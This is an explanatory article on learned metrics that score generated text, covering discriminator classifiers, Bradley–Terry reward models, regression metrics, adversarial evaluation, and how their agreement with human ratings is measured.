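# Metrics that learn to tell good generated text from bad, and how well they track human preference

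## What is a learned discriminator metric, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A learned discriminator metric is a classifier trained to distinguish text treated as good from text treated as bad. Its output on new text serves as a quality score. Developers use these metrics to check whether a change to a language model improved its writing, because models produce stories and dialogue far faster than people can read them. Human ratings remain the standard for checking automatic scores, but they are slow to collect, expensive and hard to reproduce.

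Most older automatic metrics compare a machine's text with a reference, which is a person's answer to the same prompt. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. This is a fair approach in translation because a sentence has a limited number of reasonable translations. A story opening has far more reasonable continuations, and most of them are very different from the reference. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

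*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example in which two metrics score a sensible story below one that makes little sense. Both stories are machine continuations of the prompt "Jack was at the bar." In the human reference, Jack finds a phone on the floor and returns it to the owner's friends. In the sensible machine story, he drinks too much, passes out and wakes up more than a hundred dollars poorer. In the other, he "was going to get drunk and get drunk", but starts drinking only after the bartender tells him to leave. BLEU gives the sensible story 0.14 and the other 0.20. MoverScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, gives them 0.27 and 0.35.

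Dialogue has the same problem. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie, and the other could answer "Nah, let's do something active" or "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" Both replies are fine, but they have no words in common. If the first speaker had instead asked about good movies to see, only the second reply would fit, yet the word overlap between the two replies would still be zero.

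The pattern in these hand-picked examples also holds at scale. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gathered human ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories from two collections. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings was −0.02 on one collection and −0.05 on the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is why researchers are interested in unreferenced metrics, which score a text without comparing it with a human-written answer.

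### What the classifier's output means

The texts with the label "good" are the positive examples and those with the label "bad" are the negative examples. A typical metric of this kind feeds a text x into a pretrained language model such as Google's BERT, which turns it into a list of numbers, and a final layer reduces the list to a single output D(x) between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, training adjusts the classifier to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

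L = −y log D(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − D(x))

Only one of the two terms applies to any given text. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a positive example (with natural logarithms) and 2.30 on a negative one, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Nothing in the formula mentions quality. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what such a classifier converges to if it has unlimited data and capacity. Their setting was a different one, in which a second network learns to produce samples that the classifier cannot distinguish from real data, but the result carries over directly. Let p(x) be the probability of the text under the source of the good examples and q(x) its probability under the source of the bad ones, and suppose that training uses equal numbers of each. Minimising the average loss then means choosing D(x), for every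 text, to maximise

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The ideal score measures how much likelier the text is under one source than under the other. For example, people might write a certain polite, slightly bland reply once in a million times. If the negative examples are scrambled sentences, and scrambling produces this exact reply once in 100 million times, the ideal score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the negative examples instead come from a chatbot that produces the reply ten times in a million, the ideal score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. People write the reply equally often in both cases, so the score falls only because q, the reply's probability under the negative source, is higher.

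The balance of the training data also matters, though less. With nine negative examples for every positive one, the 0.99 in the first case would fall to about 0.92. Text that neither source ever produces is a bigger problem, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero and training doesn't constrain the output at all. This is one reason to worry about distribution shift, a difference between the texts a metric was trained on and those it later scores. Real classifiers also learn from finite data, so they only approximate the ratio even on familiar text.

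The score depends on p and q, so it matters where the labels come from. The easiest option is to label human writing as good and machine output as bad, and the score then estimates whether a person wrote the text. Researchers can also use a program to damage human text, for instance by shuffling its sentences, and label the damaged copies as bad, as Guan and Huang did for their metric UNION. The score then estimates whether a text is free of that sort of damage. People can also supply the labels themselves, by voting on a website or choosing between two responses, and the score then estimates what those particular people liked. The literature calls all three of these properties "quality", though none of them is the same as quality.

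### Learning from pairs

Votes and choices lend themselves to comparison. A preference pair consists of two texts for the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and whose classic use is ranking players or teams from the results of their games. Each text gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers text a to text b depends only on the difference:

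P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person actually made:

L = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score text. Developers use reward models to evaluate text and to train other models. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted probability that people prefer one response to another, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses.

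Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind this model. Every response to a prompt has one true score. Each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. The choice of distribution is not very important. Using a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's closely related model of 1927, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models. The assumption of a single true score is less plausible for stories, because it treats a reader who loves horror and a reader who can't stand it as two noisy measurements of the same quantity.

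Reward-model data also differs from sport in how often each competitor is compared. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty to estimate one score per model. In reward-model data, a given response usually appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its score directly. The reward model has to predict the score from features of the text, and it can do so only to the extent that what it learned about those features from other responses carries over.

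For many purposes, such as picking the best of ten responses, a reward model only needs to put the responses in the right order, and the exact probabilities don't matter. Sun and colleagues therefore propose training without pairs. They label every chosen text 1 and every rejected text 0, train an ordinary classifier, and use its log-odds as the reward. In this view, reward models and classifiers of good and bad text are more similar than their separate literatures suggest.

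The margin ranking loss is a third option. Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *StoryER*, used it on stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, pairing a story that had at least 50 upvotes with one for the same prompt that had none or fewer. With s for the model's score, between 0 and 1, and m for the margin, the loss is

L = max(0, s(low) − s(high) + m)

They set the margin m to 0.3. If the popular story scores 0.8 and the unpopular one 0.4, the gap exceeds the margin and the loss is zero. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by widening the gap.

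Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of loss function matters less than the training data. They trained on the same votes with a margin loss and with cross-entropy. The model trained with the margin loss put the more popular story first in 73.93% of test pairs, compared with 72.82% for cross-entropy. Leaving out the additional training on readers' comments and on ratings of aspects such as the ending made a larger difference, lowering their ranking model's accuracy to 71.10%.

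### Metrics that predict a rating

ADEM and BLEURT also learn from human judgement, and surveys often list them beside the metrics above, but they work by regression. They train on texts with human ratings, rather than on a good class and a bad class, and learn to predict the rating. Lowe and colleagues built ADEM, a dialogue metric, from 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, each scored from 1 to 5 by a crowdworker. ADEM compares a reply with both the conversation and a human reference, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the crowdworker's score. Because squared error penalises extreme misses heavily, the predictions cluster near the average, and one reply that a person had rated 5 received 3.1. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Re-evaluating ADEM* that merely reversing the word order could make ADEM score a reply wrongly.

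Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT, which scores a candidate sentence against a reference. They first trained it on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs, made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and then fine-tuned it on human ratings with squared error as the loss. It did well on translation, where references are informative.

The advantage of a regression score is that a predicted 4 is supposed to mean what a rater means by 4, whereas a discriminator's output of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a rating. But ADEM and BLEURT both need paid human ratings and a reference, and relying on a reference brings back the one-to-many problem.

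### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a metric in much the same way whatever its training method. They collect human judgements on texts outside its training data, run the metric on those texts, and calculate how well its scores agree with the judgements.

Pearson's correlation, r, is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. It is also sensitive to outliers: Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe a noisy metric for which one far-off extra point produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, against 0.82 for Kendall's measure. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but builds it up from pairs. Take every possible pair of texts and let C be the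 number that the metric and the people put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), the share of pairs the metric gets right, and random guessing scores 50%. Tau is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 74%, roughly the StoryER result, corresponds to a tau of 0.48. The two figures describe the same performance, though people tend to read the first as good and the second as middling.

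The conversion holds only when both figures are computed on the same set of pairs. The StoryER pairs exclude every story with between 1 and 49 upvotes, and both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. The 74% on these pairs therefore does not imply a tau of 0.48 across the whole forum, and a test on pairs with closer upvote counts would presumably have given a lower figure.

Ties in human scores have become common, and they complicate the measurement of agreement. Deutsch and colleagues studied translations from the 2022 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and found that human raters had given tied scores to 53% of the English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. In their example, six texts have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two texts, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right.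 Another assigns six different scores in rising order and gets only 9 right, because it scores the four tied texts differently. Yet the most common variant of Kendall's tau is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a pairwise accuracy that counts correctly predicted ties as correct, which gives the first metric 93% and the second 60%.

LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to rate texts without further training, often give only a handful of round scores. In the same data, a GPT-4 judge gave tied scores to about 70% of the English–German pairs, while a regression metric did so for under 1%. A benchmark can make either kind of metric look better, depending on how it treats ties.

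Sampling error deserves more attention than it usually gets. Guan and Huang report a Pearson correlation of 0.37 for UNION on 400 stories. A 95% interval can be calculated by first transforming r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.388 here, with a standard error of 1/√(400 − 3), or 0.050. The interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.290 to 0.487, which converts back to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.45. So a lead of 0.05 for one metric over another on 400 texts is weak evidence by itself, although a test that accounts for both metrics having scored the same texts can detect smaller differences than these intervals suggest.

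### Single texts and whole systems

Papers can report a metric's agreement with people on single texts or on whole systems. To measure agreement on systems, researchers average each system's scores over many texts and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. The two figures can differ widely. ADEM's correlation with human scores was 0.436 on single replies and 0.954 on systems. Part of that increase is legitimate, because each system's average covered about 150 replies, and averaging cancels errors that have nothing to do with which system wrote the reply. But there were only four systems, one of which was people writing replies by hand. The confidence interval for the system-level correlation runs from just below zero to almost 1, though the formula is crude with four points.

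*The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review of earlier studies, also concludes that metrics do better at the level of systems than of sentences. Even a correlation computed on single texts can owe a good deal to differences between systems. In OpenMEVA, UNION's correlation was 0.41 on 1,000 stories pooled from five generators, but between 0.10 and 0.32 when each generator's stories were taken separately. Some of that drop is expected whenever texts are more alike in quality, but some probably arose because the pooled correlation partly reflected UNION's ability to tell weak generators from strong ones, rather than good stories from bad.

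The relevant measure of agreement depends on how the metric will be used. A developer choosing between two models needs a metric that agrees with people about which system is better. Best-of-n selection, in which a program generates n texts and keeps the one that the metric scores highest, needs a metric that agrees with people about individual texts by the same model for the same prompt. A system-level correlation of 0.95 does not show that a metric can do this.

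Translation research, where most of the work on these measures happens, now tends to report agreement on both individual translations and whole systems. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), for example, calculates Kendall's tau among the translations of each source segment and averages the results, then uses soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. Soft pairwise accuracy compares the confidence that the metric's scores and the human scores each give to one system being better than another, not just whether the two rankings match (*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, 2025). A near-tie in the wrong order therefore lowers the accuracy less than a clear mistake.

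Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, suggest a more practical yardstick, the share of human ratings that a metric saves. People rate a limited number of outputs from two systems, and the metric rates far more. A statistical correction then combines the two sets of ratings into an unbiased estimate of how much better one system is, even when the metric is biased. The share saved is roughly the square of the Pearson correlation between the human and metric score differences for the two systems on the same inputs. (*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) also argues for correlating differences rather than raw scores.) A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.37 about 14%. Because squaring discards the sign, a metric that is reliably wrong saves as many ratings as one that is reliably right. Gao and colleagues state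 that their ratio does not measure agreement.

### The ceiling that noisy labels impose

All of these measures treat the human judgement as correct, and often it isn't. Suppose that a random 20% of preference pairs carry the wrong label. A perfect metric would disagree with every one of those labels and score 80%. More generally, a metric that is right about a share a of the pairs will show a measured accuracy of

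0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

When the measured accuracy is 74%, a is 0.90. The same 74% could therefore come from a mediocre metric tested on clean labels or a very good one tested on noisy labels, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

A noise rate of 20% is plausible. Sun and colleagues calculate how often an annotator picks the truly better of two responses from a single language model, assuming that response quality is normally distributed and that close pairs are harder to judge. At one seemingly plausible setting of annotator skill and spread in quality, only 67.5% of the labels are correct. When the product of squared skill and variance in quality is ten times larger, 84.3% are correct. These percentages are also the highest agreement that a perfect metric could reach with such labels.

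The ceiling calculation assumes that annotators' errors are random. If annotators are biased towards longer answers, for example, a metric that learns the same bias can score above the ceiling by repeating their mistakes, so its high accuracy partly reflects the shared bias.

Researchers can raise the ceiling by collecting more ratings per text or discarding doubtful ones. For the longer stories in OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues rejected about 75% of the rating assignments because the worker had rated the human-written story below 4 out of 5 or a deliberately damaged one above 2. For one StoryER test set, eight annotators rated each of 400 stories, and Chen and colleagues kept the 200 on which the annotators disagreed least. Both filters make the labels more reliable, but they also remove readers with unusual taste and stories that divide opinion, so the resulting correlations apply to easier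 cases.

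## Is text that passes for human text good text?

Adversarial evaluation trains a discriminator on the labels that are easiest to collect, treating human writing as good and a system's output as bad. It automates the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. The discriminator is the judge, and an accuracy close to 50%, the rate of random guessing, counts as a sign of a good system. That conclusion is sound only if the discriminator responds to the differences readers care about and the human text is actually better.

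### Sentence endings and email replies

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, where they used it to compare two language models on a fill-in task. Each model supplied the last fifth of each sentence in a sample from a collection of e-books, mostly fiction. Comparing probabilities directly would have taken far too much computing, so they trained classifiers to separate sentences with real endings from sentences with generated ones. They defined the adversarial error as the classifier's accuracy minus 50%.

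One of the models was a conventional language model, which tended to end sentences with stock phrases such as "he said". The other, a variational autoencoder, represented the whole sentence as a list of numbers and produced more varied endings. A separate language model gave the conventional model's sentences a very slightly higher probability, so a measure based on probability would have scored the stock phrases higher. But classifiers were less accurate at telling the autoencoder's sentences from human ones. A neural classifier was 88.9% accurate on the conventional model's sentences and 85.6% accurate on the autoencoder's. For a simpler classifier that only counted words, the accuracies were 78.3% and 72.4%.

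Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, then tried the method on Smart Reply, a feature of Google's Inbox by Gmail that suggested short replies to emails. Human evaluation was awkward because engineers could not read users' messages. Kannan and Vinyals took a reply generator trained in the same way as the production model, kept it fixed, and trained a second network on pairs of an email and a reply, where half of the replies had been sent by people and half were samples from the generator. This classifier labelled 62.5% of the replies correctly.

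That accuracy says something precise about how far apart the two sources are. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best possible classifier assigns each text x to whichever source is likelier to produce it. If p(x) and q(x) are again the probabilities of the text under the human source and the machine, its accuracy is

½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)) = ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all texts. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. An accuracy of 62.5% implies a distance of at least 0.25, so at most three quarters of the probability overlaps. The true distance can be much larger, because a trained classifier can be less accurate than the best possible one. For the conventional model's sentences in the e-book experiment, the word-counting classifier implies a distance of at least 0.57, while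 the neural classifier implies at least 0.78 for the same text. The distance also doesn't show whether the machine's replies are better or worse than people's.

To find out what the Smart Reply classifier had learned, Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails. Longer replies got much higher scores, even when they were incoherent. Among replies of the same length, the classifier's ranking had an average Spearman correlation of −0.02 with the generator's likelihoods. This correlation doesn't measure agreement with people. It also isn't a sign of failure, because the ideal score depends on the ratio of p to q, so a reply that is likely under the generator can score high or low.

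The classifier gave lower scores to the replies that the generator produced most often. For the email "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the most likely one-word replies were "Yes", "No" and "yes", while the classifier scored "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah" highest.

The best case for adversarial evaluation is that the classifier learned from ordinary email, without human ratings, to detect two faults in the generated replies. They were the wrong length and relied too heavily on a few dull phrases. Engineers already knew that such generators had these faults, and Smart Reply used a good deal of post-processing and re-ranking to make its suggestions more varied. But a developer who didn't know about the faults could have discovered them by using the classifier.

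However, detecting a fault is easier than grading replies. "Ya" is rarer than "Yes" but no better as an answer, and an incoherent long reply is worse than a coherent short one. Kannan and Vinyals acknowledged having no evidence that a system that lowered the classifier's accuracy would do better in human evaluation. They also noted that replies sampled at random from the model's probabilities were harder for a classifier to detect than replies found by beam search, which looks for the most likely wording. Yet people had generally found that some search improves replies.

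### A high score for incoherent replies

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) turned the method into a score called adversarial success, which is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy. A score of 0 means the classifier labelled everything correctly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. But a useless classifier also produces 0.5, so a system can look excellent because its evaluator is bad. Li and colleagues therefore proposed testing the evaluator on four tasks with known answers.

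| Positive examples | Negative examples | Correct adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random utterances | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with each reply replaced by the line that followed it | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average gap between an evaluator's score and the correct score over the four tasks. Li and colleagues tried four evaluators. The error was highest (0.232) for one that used only word counts and lowest (0.152) for one that combined neural and word-based features. For their main results they chose a neural evaluator with an error of 0.193 because it could learn end to end.

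An error of 0.193 is high, since random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on every task and an average error of only 0.25. An evaluator should come very close to the ideal accuracy on the first two rows of the table, because nothing distinguishes the examples there. If so, nearly all of the 0.193 comes from the last two rows, where the evaluator's average accuracy was only about 61%. It was poor at judging whether a reply fits the conversation. But on machine replies, the same type of evaluator was more than 90% accurate for six of the seven systems and settings that Li and colleagues compared. It presumably relied on features of machine text that have little to do with whether the reply makes sense.

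The exception was random sampling, with an adversarial success of 0.372, nearly four times the next best result of 0.098. But many of the sampled replies were incoherent or ungrammatical. One of them, to a remark about doctors testing someone's response to conditioning, was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". An adversarial success of 0.372 corresponds to an accuracy of 62.8%, almost the same as the one for Smart Reply, where the machine replies were also samples.

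Li and colleagues recognised the problem and added another check, in which a classifier tries to separate a system's replies from human replies picked at random. The classifier's accuracy was about 94% or 95% for five of the seven settings but only 68% for sampling. So the sampled replies were hard to tell from human ones partly because they resembled human replies to some other question.

Adversarial success matched human preference in one comparison. Li and colleagues trained a dialogue system to produce replies that a classifier would label as human, and human judges compared it with an earlier system. The judges preferred the new system's reply in 62% of cases and the earlier system's in 18%, and called the rest ties. The best version of the new system also had slightly higher adversarial success than the earlier system. But the judges did not rate sampled replies, where the metric most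 needed checking.

### Where readers and classifiers disagree

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, trained a classifier to tell real exchanges, taken from films and telephone calls, from exchanges with a random last line, and gave people the same task. On new examples, the classifier's accuracy was between 58% and 74%, depending on the collection, and people's was between 64% and 68%.

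They then replaced the random lines with replies from a simple chatbot. People's accuracy fell to between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The classifier's accuracy was 57%, 63% and 70% on the three collections. Each test had only 60 passages, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way and only the 70% is clearly above chance. The classifier's verdicts showed almost no agreement with the human majority's.

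People accepted between 66% and 80% of this basic chatbot's replies as real, and about the same share of the real replies. By the logic of the Turing test the chatbot had passed, but probably because one or two lines of context leave room for almost any reply. Readers' failure to recognize a reply as fake is therefore only weak evidence that the reply is good.

Longer texts give readers more evidence of whether a person wrote them. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) used 12 text generators to produce Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. They asked 900 crowdworkers to label 3,600 reviews, half of them written by people, as real or fake. Each review received five votes, and the majority was right 73% of the time. Four of the study's seven classifiers were more accurate.

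Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the generators by how often their reviews passed as real. None of the seven classifiers' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking. For example, the classifiers usually ranked generators trained against a classifier near the top, but people easily recognized their reviews as fake.

The likely reason is variety. The generators with the least varied output were the easiest for the classifiers to detect and the hardest for people. If a generator keeps writing much the same plausible review, each one looks fine by itself. A crowdworker saw 10 fake reviews, too few to notice the repetition, whereas the classifiers were trained on about 255,000. Both reactions are reasonable, because variety matters to a website that publishes thousands of a generator's reviews but hardly at all to someone reading a single one.

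A classifier trained on one generator's output may also score other generators unfairly, so Gârbacea and colleagues pooled the output of all 12 in training. The pooled classifiers ranked the generators much as the best single-generator classifiers did, so pooling seems to have made little difference. Word-overlap metrics agreed with people better than the classifiers did, and BLEU agreed best. BLEU had failed on stories, but the references here were the ten human reviews most similar to each machine review, so overlap measured whether a review resembled anything people write rather than whether it matched one particular answer.

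The crowdworkers were looking for fakes, not rating quality, so the study doesn't show which generator wrote the best reviews. Guan and Huang did have quality ratings for stories, and the scores of a classifier trained on human and machine text had almost no correlation with those ratings.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found that changing how a language model's next word is chosen can make its text harder for people to detect but easier for classifiers. They used only OpenAI's GPT-2 and varied only the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities. Untruncated sampling draws on the whole vocabulary, so it sometimes picks a very unlikely word. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely words, with k set to 40 here. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities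 add up to a threshold, set to 96% here.

For each method, they trained a BERT classifier to distinguish about 250,000 generated excerpts from as many human-written ones taken from web pages. University students did the same task after going through ten examples together. The table gives accuracies on excerpts of 192 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Sampling method | Classifier accuracy | Student accuracy |
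|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus (96%) | 81% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 71% |

The student figures come from only 475 judgements, and Ippolito and colleagues treat nucleus and untruncated sampling as equally hard for people. Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Removing unlikely words prevents the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice, but it also makes common words too common. Under top-k sampling, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the probability, whereas human text needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. Readers miss this because they don't count words, but a classifier can detect it easily.

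A developer who chose the setting with the lowest classifier accuracy would therefore pick untruncated sampling, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and get more of the errors that bother readers.

The same experiments measured how badly a classifier can overfit to its negative examples. A classifier trained on top-k text was 90.1% accurate on more top-k text, 57.1% on nucleus samples and 43.8%, worse than guessing, on untruncated samples, although all three came from the same language model. Training on a mixture of the three gave accuracies between 72% and 89%. Kannan and Vinyals had suggested that each research group could share a classifier trained on its own system, so that a new system could be tested against several. These results suggest that many of the shared classifiers would be nearly useless on other systems, and that a new system could score well because its text was unfamiliar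 to the classifiers.

### Ratings of whole systems

The evidence for classifier accuracy as a metric is more favourable when researchers compare whole systems and train a new classifier for each one. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this in *MAUVE* while testing their own metric, also called MAUVE, which compares large samples of machine and human text. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, a clustering algorithm sorts the texts into groups (500 by default), and the score reflects how similarly the human and machine texts are spread over the groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions are the same.

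People compared web-text continuations from eight versions of GPT-2, which differed in size and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with their judgements was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.86 for how sensible and 0.81 for how interesting. Pillutla and colleagues had no human ratings for news and stories and compared MAUVE with classifier accuracy instead. Text from systems with higher MAUVE scores was harder for a classifier to detect, with rank correlations of 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories.

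Classifier accuracy and human ratings both track MAUVE, so it is plausible that they also track each other. Correlations this high would guarantee a fairly strong link if all three measurements came from the same texts, but the human ratings and the classifier accuracies came from different kinds of text. The result on reviews, where classifiers and people ranked the generators in conflicting orders, is a reason for caution. The two findings may both be right. A larger GPT-2 model tends to be better than a smaller one in most respects, so almost any sensible measure will rank it higher. The review generators differed more in kind, and some gained variety at the expense of plausibility.

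Closeness to human text also predicted "human-like" better than "interesting" (0.95 versus 0.81). With only eight systems, that difference amounts to a few changes of place in the ranking, so it is at most a hint that sounding human and being worth reading are separate qualities.

### Is the human text better?

All of these methods treat any human text as the standard, though some of it is poor. In the study of Amazon reviews, the majority vote of crowdworkers labelled about 12% of the real reviews as fake. Workers said they were suspicious of reviews that were vague, too formal or lacking in emotion, but plenty of people write like that. Some of the "human" reviews may also have come from bots. When Gârbacea and colleagues used the majority votes instead of the true source as the correct answer, the classifiers' rankings of the generators moved closer to the human ranking, though BLEU's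 ranking was still closer.

The systems of 2015 to 2019 often produced repetitive or incoherent text, so it was fairly safe to assume that human text was better on average. That assumption is less safe now. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

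When the AI systems worked from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human writers. Lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts' preference reversed. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. AI-text detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

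The results for prompted text support the idea behind adversarial evaluation. Experts disliked the same passages that the software could detect, and the researchers attribute the reversal to the disappearance of AI quirks such as a high density of clichés. A classifier that detects those quirks detects something that expert readers dislike, much as the Smart Reply classifier detected dull replies.

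The approach fails after fine-tuning, because a detector that flags almost none of the fine-tuned passages can't show that experts now prefer them to the human ones. Training a new classifier on those passages would not fix this, even if it found some remaining difference, because the preferred passages would be the negative examples and the classifier would learn to give them low scores.

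## How does a metric learn from deliberately damaged human text?

Using damaged human text as the negative examples takes little effort, requires no human ratings and, unlike adversarial evaluation, doesn't assume that the output of current language models is bad. Researchers can also choose which faults the metric should learn to detect, though it may learn little about faults they didn't think to include. The main metrics of this kind date from 2017 to 2021, and newer evaluators have since largely replaced them.

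### Random replies

The simplest kind of damage breaks the link between two sentences but leaves the sentences themselves intact. In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) trained a dialogue metric on about 1.45 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese online forum. The positive examples were messages with their real replies, and the negative examples were the same messages with replies drawn at random from the rest of the data. A neural network took a message and a reply as input and gave a score between 0 and 1. A margin loss, like the one in StoryER, trained it to score the real reply higher than the random one.

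The formula for the ideal score makes clear what random replies can teach. It assumes cross-entropy rather than a margin loss, but the incentive is much the same. Let p(r | m) be the probability that people give reply r to message m, and p(r) the reply's frequency across all messages. The ideal score is

D = p(r | m) / (p(r | m) + p(r))

If people answer "I don't know" equally often to every message, that reply always scores 0.5. A remark about a new film might be 50 times as common after a question about films as it is overall, so it scores 50/51, or 0.98, there. If clumsy wording makes a reply a thousand times rarer, both its probability after the message and its overall probability fall by the same factor, so the score stays the same. The metric can therefore learn whether a reply fits the message and to mark down replies that would fit anywhere. The random replies are as well written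 as the real ones, so telling them apart doesn't require learning about grammar, repetition or self-contradiction.

RUBER also has a referenced part, which uses word vectors to compare the reply with the human reply. Nine volunteers rated replies from two dialogue systems as 0, 1 or 2. The unreferenced part's Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.43 for a system that retrieved existing replies and 0.42 for one that generated new ones. Averaging the two parts raised the correlations to 0.49 and 0.45. The volunteers' average correlation with each other was only 0.50 and 0.47, so Tao and colleagues described RUBER as close to human agreement. That is a fairly low standard, since it mostly reflects how often people disagree about a single reply.

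Relevance matters less in stories, which can stay on topic and still make no sense. Guan and Huang tested a BERT-based version of RUBER's unreferenced part, trained on story openings with random continuations. Its scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.14 on one collection of stories and 0.16 on another. For OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues inserted repeated phrases and sentences into human stories. The metric's scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the presence of this repetition.

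### From an error survey to four kinds of damage

UNION's negative examples imitate the mistakes of story generators. Guan and Huang collected 381 unreasonable stories from GPT-2 and other generators trained on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. Seven annotators labelled the errors in each story. They found conflicting logic, such as causes and effects in the wrong order, in 67.5% of the stories. They found poor coherence, meaning unrelated things or events in an otherwise sensible plot, in 56.2%, scenes too chaotic to follow in 50.4%, and repeated plots in 44.1%. About three quarters of the stories had more than one type of error.

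Guan and Huang then wrote a program that can damage human stories in four ways. It randomly chooses how many techniques to apply: one (50% probability), two (20%), three (20%) or four (10%). It then randomly chooses that many different techniques. The last column of the table follows from those probabilities.

| Damage | What the program does | Chance on the first draw | Share of damaged stories affected |
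|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffles the sentences | 40% | 63% |
| Substitution | Replaces 15% of the keywords, or swaps a sentence for one from another story | 30% | 55% |
| Altered negation | Adds or removes words such as "not" | 20% | 44% |
| Repetition | Repeats a run of one to four words, or repeats a sentence and deletes the next one | 10% | 29% |

To replace a keyword, the program looks for its antonym in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. If it finds none, it picks a random keyword of the same part of speech. A damaged story has 1.9 kinds of damage on average, slightly fewer than the 2.2 types of error per story in the survey.

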